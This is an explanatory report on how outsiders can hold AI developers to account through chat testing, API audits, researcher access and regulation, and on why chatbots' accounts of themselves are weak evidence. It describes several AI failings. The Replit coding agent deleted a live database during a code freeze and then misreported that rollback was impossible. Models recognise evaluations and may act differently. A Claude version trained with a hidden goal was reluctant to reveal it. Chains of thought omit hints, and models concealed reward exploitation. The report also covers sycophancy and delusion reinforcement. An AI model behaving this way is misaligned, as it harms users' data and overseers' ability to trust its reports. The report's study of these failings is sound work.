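# How outsiders can hold AI developers to account: product feedback, researcher access and audits

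## What outsiders need to know, and the channels open to them

Holding an AI developer to account means getting the company to explain what its model does, answer questions about it, and bear some consequence when the answers are bad. This is difficult because the company knows much more than anyone else. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to a figure cited in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI, which runs it, has the training data, the internal test results, the logs of those users' conversations and the staff who made the decisions. An outsider who wants to learn about a deployed model (one that people outside the company can already use) usually starts by typing prompts into it and reading the replies.

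### What accountability requires

People use the word "accountability" loosely. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can put questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a single person, such as a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

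Bovens was writing about European public officials, but his definition also applies fairly well to private companies. He allows that the obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. But he doesn't count it as accountability when an organisation gives the general public information on subjects of its own choosing and nobody is in a position to press for more. Transparency gives a forum information it can use, but doesn't guarantee that any forum will use it.

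Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions, since some would count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. Bovens includes it because otherwise calling an organisation to account would be no different from receiving its information. Bad publicity counts as a sanction, as well as formal penalties such as fines. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An AI company that describes itself as accountable is normally claiming the virtue, and outsiders can check whether the mechanism also exists.

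Outsiders also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can't tell who did what. One of his remedies is to treat the organisation as the actor. That is sensible here, and it means the company has to answer for the chatbot. The chatbot has no obligation to anybody and nothing to lose, so whatever it writes about itself is at most evidence that a person still has to check.

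### Model, product and API

The model is the trained network, which takes in text and computes what text should come next. Companies save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may swap one for another without changing the name users see. The product is the whole service a user meets, including the model, its filters, its memory, tools such as web search, and a system prompt (standing instructions the company gives the model before the user's first message). The API is a paid interface that lets programs send text to a model and get its replies, usually without the rest of the product.

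A language model has no clock and learns from text that stops at some point in the past, so it needs to be given the current date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, its assistant, Claude, gets a system prompt at the start of every conversation in the company's web and phone apps. An earlier version of the page listed the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. Claude can therefore read the date from its instructions in the app, but if someone asks for the date through the API with nothing added, the same model has to guess or admit that it doesn't know. Anthropic also states that its updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search switched off. It doesn't publish the versions used when search is on.

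More is at stake with health advice. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation site and put each one three times to GPT-5.3 through the API, through ordinary ChatGPT, and through ChatGPT Health, the product's health mode. Health mode turned on automatically for only 42 of the 50 questions. Replies averaged 268 words through the API, 377 in ChatGPT and 373 in Health. The model asked the user for more information in 54% of runs through the API, 76% in ChatGPT and 91% in Health.

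The medical content differed much less. The conditions, tests and treatments mentioned in the replies overlapped almost as much between access routes as between repeated runs on a single route. But with GPT-5.4, several of the gaps between the API and the product reversed, and the API replies asked for more information than the product's did. So a researcher can't adjust an API result by a known amount to get the product's behaviour.

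### Agreement with false beliefs

A user, a reporter and a regulator might all ask whether an AI assistant agrees with users' false beliefs more often than it did last month. This is part of what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. The question is about the product, where people bring their beliefs, but most published testing goes through the API.

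A model can be much more sycophantic in its product than through its API. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their web pages and the matching APIs. Their sycophancy test uses 100 posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a version rewritten to reverse who was at fault, and counts how often the model sides with the poster both times. On a scale where higher means less sycophantic, the average score was 79.1% through the APIs and 67.2% in the products. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the product. GPT-5.3 Instant scored slightly higher in the product, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

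The companies don't reveal which checkpoint serves which route, so part of the gap may come from different models under one name, as Wang and colleagues stress. Taking someone's side in a quarrel is also related to agreeing that the moon landings were faked, but not the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) comes closer, with scores for how far models validate pseudo-science. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. An outsider who tested only the API would have thought GPT-4.1's web product worse than it was and Gemini 3 Pro's better.

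The "last month" part of the question is even harder. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a user sliding into conspiracy theories, mania or home-made physics. Graders marked bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, harmful advice, treating a delusion as true) and good behaviour (pushing back, calming things down, steering the conversation elsewhere, suggesting outside help). The team then compared its ChatGPT-5 results, collected through the API in early October 2025, with an existing benchmark's mid-August results for the same 14 opening prompts. Bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, and the ratio had roughly reversed by October.

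Fourteen conversations per date is a small sample, but a swing of that size is hard to attribute to chance. The API name was gpt-5-chat-latest on both dates, and "latest" suggests that the name points to whichever version is current. Nobody outside OpenAI could have told from the October answers alone that anything had changed. Kirgis and colleagues could see the change only because someone had run the prompts in August and kept the results.

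### Seven questions, and what it takes to answer them

How much an outsider needs to see depends on what the outsider is asking. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), gave the example of a researcher checking whether an application produces unlawfully discriminatory results, who may need only its inputs and outputs. Other inquiries, on the agency's account, could require design decisions and governance controls. Applied to the false-beliefs case, the usual questions sort themselves like this:

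| Question | In the false-beliefs case | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Will the assistant ever agree that vaccines contain tracking chips? | Outputs. One saved chat is enough for "ever". |
| How often? | In what share of conversations? | Outputs, for a chosen set of test prompts. For real conversations, usage logs. |
| To whom? | More for people with memory switched on, or on the free plan? | Outputs from test accounts, in part. For actual users, company records. |
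| Since when? | Did it start in the past month? | Outputs, if somebody saved earlier ones. Otherwise, the company's log of changes. |
| Why? | A new checkpoint, a reworded system prompt, a filter? | Records of changes, experiments on the separate parts, engineers. |
| Did the company know? | Had internal tests or complaints pointed to it before release? | Test reports, internal messages, staff. |
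| What did the company do about it? | Did it reverse the change, warn users, or wait? | Outputs show whether the behaviour stopped. Records and staff show who decided what. |

A researcher who writes 200 test prompts learns how the assistant handles those prompts, but not how often it confirms real users' mistakes. That depends on what users type, and the company has that information.

Wang and colleagues tried to work out from outside why chat products and their APIs gave different results. They added publicly circulating system prompts for the chat products to their API requests and reran the tests. For the five models they could do this with, the average gap between API and product, regardless of direction, went from 6.5 percentage points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness and reasoning effort didn't explain the gap either. They concluded that unless researchers can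 intervene on individual parts of the service, they can't tell whether a shift came from a new checkpoint, revised instructions, some other component or a combination. Running more chats also can't show whether the company knew, because the outputs don't contain that evidence.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing to describe how much an examiner can see, and adds a category of its own.

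- Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. Chatting with a product and calling an API both count.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word, or its full chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which companies often hide or summarise).
- White-box access covers the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and its internal computations, along with the ability to retrain it.
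- Outside-the-box access is access to information about the model: training data, internal tests, incident records, the people who built it.

The last of these four is separate from the others, and progress on the first three doesn't necessarily provide it. A researcher who has all of a model's weights may not know what the managers knew or when, and an investigator may read the managers' e-mails without ever using the model.

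Casper and colleagues argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny than queries alone (black-box access). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, partly because it is easy to ask an AI system the same question repeatedly, and partly because the results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The second reason holds only when the auditor queries the system that people use. Given the 2026 comparisons of products with APIs, readers of a black-box audit need to know which system the auditor had access to.

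### The channels

Outsiders have eight main ways in, running from the chat window to the legal inquiry.

- Anyone with an account can chat with the product and keep the answers.
- Users can send feedback through the product, with a thumbs-down button or a report form, and the company decides what happens to it.
- Researchers can test in bulk through the API, or by automating the web page, which a company's terms of service may forbid.
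- Outsiders can collect records of real use, such as chats that users donate, chats that leak, and chats that come out in court files.
- A company can contract an external evaluator, an organisation outside it that tests its models or reviews its safety claims.
- A company can take in embedded evaluators, whose staff work on its premises or systems with internal tools and documents.
- An independent auditor can check the company's claims against a stated standard, with sight of information that isn't public.
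- A regulator, a legislature or a court can open an inquiry and use the law to demand records and testimony.

No single channel has to supply everything in Bovens's definition. He points out that the forum which exposes a failing often lacks the power to punish it. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, publish what they find, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. AI oversight could divide the work in the same way. A researcher who shows that an assistant endorsed more false beliefs in October than in September can't make the company explain why. A regulator with that power may not know there is anything to ask about until it sees the researcher's results.

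## What a set of chats can measure

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A set of chats is therefore a sample, and testers can calculate in advance how large a difference a sample of that size is likely to reveal. A few dozen chats are rarely enough to tell whether an assistant agrees with false beliefs more often than it did last month, unless the change is very large.

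### The arithmetic

Suppose an assistant confirms the user's mistake in a fraction p of chats about false beliefs, and that the chats are independent. The chance that none of n chats contains this failure is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the assistant fails in 1 chat out of 10,000, a researcher who runs 300 chats has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure. For a 95% chance, the researcher needs about 30,000 chats.

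A researcher who sees no failures can also use the formula to find how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 chats without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Finding one failure in 300 doesn't let the researcher estimate the rate much more precisely, since the usual 95% interval then runs from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 54.

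Comparing two months takes more chats than measuring one. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Meeting it takes roughly 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² chats from each month, where p₁ and p₂ are the two months' failure rates.

| Goal | Failure rate | Chats needed |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one failure (95% chance) | 1 in 100 | 300 |
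| See at least one failure (95% chance) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Tell two versions apart | 10% against 20% | 200 per version |
| Tell two versions apart | 1% against 2% | 2,300 per version |
| Tell two versions apart | 0.01% against 0.02% | 235,000 per version |

One person could run the 200 chats, but the 2,300 would be much harder if they have to go through the real product. When Kirgis and colleagues ran 28 conversations on ChatGPT's website, research assistants pasted in every message by hand, for 20 turns per conversation. Their measure of how far ChatGPT-5 escalated a conversation averaged 0.28 per turn, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. With 14 conversations, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 0.03 to 0.53.

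The figures in the table are also optimistic, because they assume independent chats and an error-free grader. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a study that reports a rise in bad answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the formula above, confirming that rise takes about 4,000 chats per version, even if the grader, usually an AI model, makes no mistakes. Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the researcher compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a claimed change has to be larger than that.

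When a researcher rewords one question six ways, the six results aren't independent, so Kaplan treats the whole question as the unit. He also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If an error bar is half its true width, the researcher needs four times as many chats to reach the reported precision. Giving both versions the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt takes fewer chats than comparing two separate averages.

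### Screenshots without a denominator

By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the figure. The total is probably higher now, since OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, up from about 700 million a week in mid-2025.

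At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 250,000 failures a day. That is too high for the running question, because most messages give the assistant no false belief to confirm. By UNU's figures, about one message in ten involves tutoring, so the same rate within tutoring alone would mean 25,000 failures a day. A tester with 300 chats would probably have seen none of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch for developers, whose test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while their deployed models handle billions a day.

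A viral screenshot is weak evidence of how often a failure happens. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure would still happen 2,500 times a day, enough for examples to keep appearing on social media. The number of bad replies that people post depends on how many messages they send, how often the assistant fails, and how likely they are to post a failure when they see one. Only the failure rate shows whether the product got worse, but the other two can change on their own. For example, after a newspaper story about chatbots and delusions, more people look for examples of them.

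Users' impressions have the same defect. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If the failure rate stays the same, they also see 50% more failures a day. During a 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 was getting worse, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws once the novelty had worn off.

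The companies' usage logs contain better numbers. Kirgis and colleagues note that the public has little beyond anecdotes and individual cases, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, which outsiders cannot verify.

### The choice of prompts

A bigger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for poorly chosen prompts. The best-known case is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, which used 500 numbers, GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American was among the outlets that reported the result, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

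All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, gave the same models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime. The models' usual guess had changed, and this looked like a collapse in accuracy because the original test contained only primes. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires in an expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which companies adjust cheaply and often. They read the results as evidence only that behaviour had changed.

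Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how each side chose its composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March version of GPT-4 could correctly rule out numbers divisible by 2 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, which removed the easy cases.

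The study did establish that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, its answers averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, because the model had stopped showing any steps. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced that finding. In a talk later that year (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), they asked more generally whether a test measures something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt.

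A test of whether an assistant corrects false beliefs can go wrong in the same way. If every prompt contains a mistake, an assistant that has started contradicting everybody will get a perfect score. So the set also needs prompts that contain true beliefs, including ones that sound odd.

How failures are spread across prompts also matters. An average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt carries that small risk, or that one prompt in 10,000 fails every time. Jones and colleagues allow for this by giving each prompt its own failure probability, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They observe that the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to fail. If a researcher's 200 prompts include none of those, running each one a thousand times won't reveal that risk.

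### Memory, routing and hidden instructions

Testers usually start from a clean account, because earlier chats could affect later ones. Kirgis and colleagues opened new accounts and used ChatGPT's temporary chats for this reason, so their results describe how the assistant responds to users with no chat history. They suspect that memory makes delusion-reinforcing replies worse, but couldn't test this. Other researchers could build up accounts with months of history, but each account would represent one invented user, and the product has hundreds of millions of users.

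OpenAI also passes some sensitive conversations to models that reason at length before answering, and Kirgis and colleagues found no way to test this routing at scale. Whether a model reasons first could matter a good deal. Kaplan retrained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share went above three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This was one small model, damaged deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial products. But testers who don't know whether a model reasoned before replying may not know which of two quite different behaviours they have measured.

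System prompts can change without any change to the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X. xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Users could see strange replies during those incidents but could not trace them to an instruction.

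### Unannounced changes and lost versions

Chen and colleagues could compare March with June because OpenAI still offered both versions through its API. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out at the time that OpenAI kept such snapshots for only a few months, which makes research on them hard to reproduce. Users of the chat product can't choose last month's assistant. If nobody ran the false-belief prompts in September, nobody can measure the September rate from chats in October. Willison thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story in the GPT-4 dispute.

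Researchers have since built tests for whether an API serves the model it names. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested commercial services offering Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta has published. They collected about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from every service, and a matching set from the published weights, then compared the replies character by character. An endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a particular model, fails if its replies differ from the reference replies more than the replies within each set differ from one another. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed.

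The test needs a reference. Anyone can download one for Llama, but for ChatGPT or Claude, outsiders can only use replies they saved earlier. If new replies differ from the saved ones, outsiders can tell that something changed but not what.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to watch for changes. They send the letter "x", ask for one token of output (a word or a piece of one), and record the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages over successive 24-hour windows and flag only large jumps. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

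Over more than four months of 2025, researchers tracked 189 endpoints and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They flagged none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so API results don't always shift over time. The researchers had no independent record of changes to check the 37 against. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. The method also needs word probabilities, so it requires grey-box rather than black-box access. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

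Some services substitute models outright. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers don't. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Such checks are probabilistic, and the other 14 services may be better or worse. Still, some published results may come from a different model than the one the paper names.

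Substitution is harder to catch when a provider swaps the model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, explains that honest providers also alter their outputs through undocumented settings, such as the amount of randomness or a default system prompt. Those settings tend to shift all the replies a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most replies normal and a few that look out of place for the named model. The company's method looks for those few. The claims that it works come from the company itself, and a tester with a handful of chats would have too few replies to try it.

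### When the model detects a test

Even a representative set of prompts can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. Models do pick up on the difference between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal signals of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 for all six on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading those signals requires white-box access. Someone who can only chat with a model can't see whether it has detected a test, and what the model says about this is weak evidence.

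It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do so. They could then make it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal signals. The experiment shows that the problem can exist in a model trained to have it, but in ordinary models the effect has often been small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who compared models' compliance when they appeared to be under observation and when they did not, and found a gap above 1% in only 5 of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' written remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do.

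Kaplan also checked his own results, and the prompts that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others. But he reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model in 2026 because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. An effect that is small on average across many models could still be large in the newest ones.

Ordinary chats may suit the false-belief question better than 200 one-line questions in a standard format, because a long, untidy conversation in which someone talks about their mother's vaccination looks more like real use. But a model may also look better in chat than in other settings. Kaplan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave a misbehaving model further safety training on chat-style prompts. Its chat results improved, but it kept misbehaving when it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks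 with tools.

### What chatting does well

One chat is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. If a company states that its assistant never endorses a conspiracy theory, a single genuine transcript of it doing so disproves the claim, however rare the behaviour is. The transcript is stronger evidence if the tester can reproduce the result, or can at least show the whole conversation instead of only the worst reply.

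Chats also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Kirgis and colleagues graded chats on eight behaviours. In one conversation about vaccine conspiracies, ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials, and then to write a fake company denial. In another, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at the hospital. ChatGPT-5 went along with this, and its replies counted as good behaviour under the grading scheme.

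A finding like this can become a test. The tester saves the opening message, the date, the subscription plan and the settings, runs the same opening many times, and repeats those runs a month later.

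## Why a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence

When an assistant agrees that vaccines contain tracking chips, users often ask it why it did so. Assistants usually answer fluently, and many apologise, but the same process produces both the mistake and the explanation. The explanation is useful evidence only if the model had information about what caused the mistake and that information affected its answer.

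### How a model differs from an employee

Suppose a reporter asks an engineer at the company why the assistant grew more agreeable in October. The engineer may have attended the meeting that approved the change, and can look up the change log or ask a colleague. The engineer may also lie, but takes a risk in doing so. This access to events and records makes the engineer worth asking, even without a clear view of their own mind. People often make up explanations for their own behaviour, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, citing the psychological literature.

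The model has its weights and its context, which consists of the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any memory, files or search results the product supplies. The context normally doesn't include other users' chats, the company's test results or meeting minutes. Training shaped the weights, but it didn't give the model a record of what the company did and why. When an assistant correctly describes its maker's privacy policy, it is probably repeating public text, and a reporter would do better to read the policy.

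The company also trains the model in how to describe itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, not because it inspected its own architecture. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, also asked public versions of Claude, and unreleased versions that the company had trained to avoid refusals, whether they could detect a "thought" planted in their processing. When nothing had been planted, the public versions almost never claimed to detect one, while some of the low-refusal versions often did. Each public version and its low-refusal counterpart had started from the same pretrained model, so the later training had changed what the models reported about their own processing. Anthropic's researchers also trained a version of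 Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and it was reluctant to reveal the goal when they asked directly, according to their 2025 summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

The wording of the question matters too. "Did the company make you more agreeable to keep people subscribed?" suggests that the asker expects a yes, and a sycophantic model is likely to give one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own outputs, lists sycophancy as one reason to doubt those explanations. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision being explained.

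A company can script its chatbot's answers on sensitive matters such as a lawsuit or a safety incident. It can put approved wording, or an instruction to decline, in the system prompt. It can also train the model to respond this way, which is harder to see. Users can rarely check, since even Anthropic doesn't publish every version of its system prompt. A scripted reply may be accurate, but it is an unattributed company statement, and readers can't tell it from a guess by the model.

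### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent, which builds software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database and told him that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work in this case. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

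Replit's public quick-start guide, quoted by the technology site The Stack, already contained the right answer. It describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. He couldn't tell which from the chat, but he didn't need to know that to check whether a rollback was possible. Assistants make similar false statements about their service when they wrongly claim to have forwarded a complaint.

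Much of the press coverage relied on what the agent wrote when Lemkin questioned it afterwards. Fortune put the agent's apology in its headline. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent had "admitted" to panicking and had apparently tried to cover up its actions. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated as fact the agent's false claim that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, then a few lines later reported the chief executive's statement that the company had backups.

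The only evidence in the coverage that the agent "panicked" is the agent's own text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful account. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and that this should never have been possible. According to Fortune, the company responded by separating the two kinds of database automatically, improving rollback and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Those changes suggest that the agent had permissions it shouldn't have had. Lemkin could hold Masad to what he wrote. California Insider reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund, which an apology from the agent could not have got him.

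### Grok's suspension from X

On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reported that nobody gave an official reason. When users asked Grok why, it gave several explanations. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quoted one reply that attributed the suspension to Grok's posts accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and another that attributed it to answers people had seen as antisemitic. In a third reply, Grok denied the suspension and called the screenshot a fake. The Indian outlet BOOM found a French reply that attributed the suspension to statistics on homicide rates by race, and a Portuguese one that suggested bugs or mass reporting by users.

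Someone who asked Grok only once would have received a single confident reason. The contradictions became visible because many people asked and posted the replies. But asking repeatedly wouldn't have identified the true reason. NDTV noted that Grok kept giving the Gaza explanation in other posts, which shows only that it was likely to produce that answer.

Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended", The Hill reported. He had an interest in playing the matter down and gave no details, so his account is also weak evidence of the cause. But his claim about Grok is plausible, because X made the decision and Grok had no way to get the reason unless somebody put it into Grok's context.

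News outlets used Grok's replies in different ways. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) used one of Grok's explanations as its headline. AFP led with the conflict between the explanations, though it also wrote that Grok had "lashed out" at Musk for censoring it. Gizmodo counted at least three incompatible answers and presented them as evidence that the chatbot was unreliable, a conclusion the replies could support.

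### Mental arithmetic

Both of those cases depended on facts outside the model. A model might do better on questions about its own processing, and researchers can test this when they have access to its internals.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

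*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* offers an explanation for why a model's account of its arithmetic can differ from how it does the arithmetic. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it learned to do arithmetic separately, by getting sums right, and nothing in training required the two to match. Claude also claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote plausible steps that led to that answer.

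These are a few short examples from one model. The researchers say that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on simple prompts, and that understanding the results for a few dozen words takes hours of human work. A user reading Claude's account of the sum would have had no reason to doubt it, since the steps it described do give 95.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Experiments with hints can cover far more cases because they don't require looking inside the model. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a user's suggested answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

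*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known study of this kind, published in 2025 by a team led by Chen (not the Chen of the GPT-4 study). The team tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with six types of hint. When a hint had changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it. In a further test, training led models to exploit hints more to earn reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

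Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. Across 41,832 runs with and without hints, the hints changed the answer in 10,276. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 don't describe every model. Models disclosed hints that appealed to sycophancy only 53.9% of the time.

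The exact percentages depend on how researchers grade the text. Young graded the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

Young's other finding matters more to people using a chat product, because they mostly see only the final answer. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Some outside evaluators can read the full chain of thought.

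The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary prompts, where one sign of the problem is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with different reasoning. Reasoning models did better than others, but not perfectly.

### Planted concepts

Lindsey tested more directly whether a model can report on its own state, by changing something inside the model and checking whether its report changed to match. Anthropic announced the experiment in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

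Lindsey recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it responded to a request to talk about a particular word. Subtracting the average for other words left a pattern representing that word. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might plant thoughts in its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. The test counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported a planted thought before writing the word, and named the thought correctly.

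In Lindsey's tests with 50 words, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the planted concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. It reported no planted thoughts in 100 trials where Lindsey planted nothing, so the successes weren't lucky guesses. In one failure, the planted word was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but went on to mention that the ocean was calm. The result also depended on preparing the model for the test. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had picked up the planted concept.

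In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply, and Claude then described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread at an earlier point, Claude treated the word as intended. This suggests that a model can draw on how it processed the conversation, as well as on the transcript, when it explains an earlier answer. Its explanation can therefore be wrong if someone has interfered with that processing.

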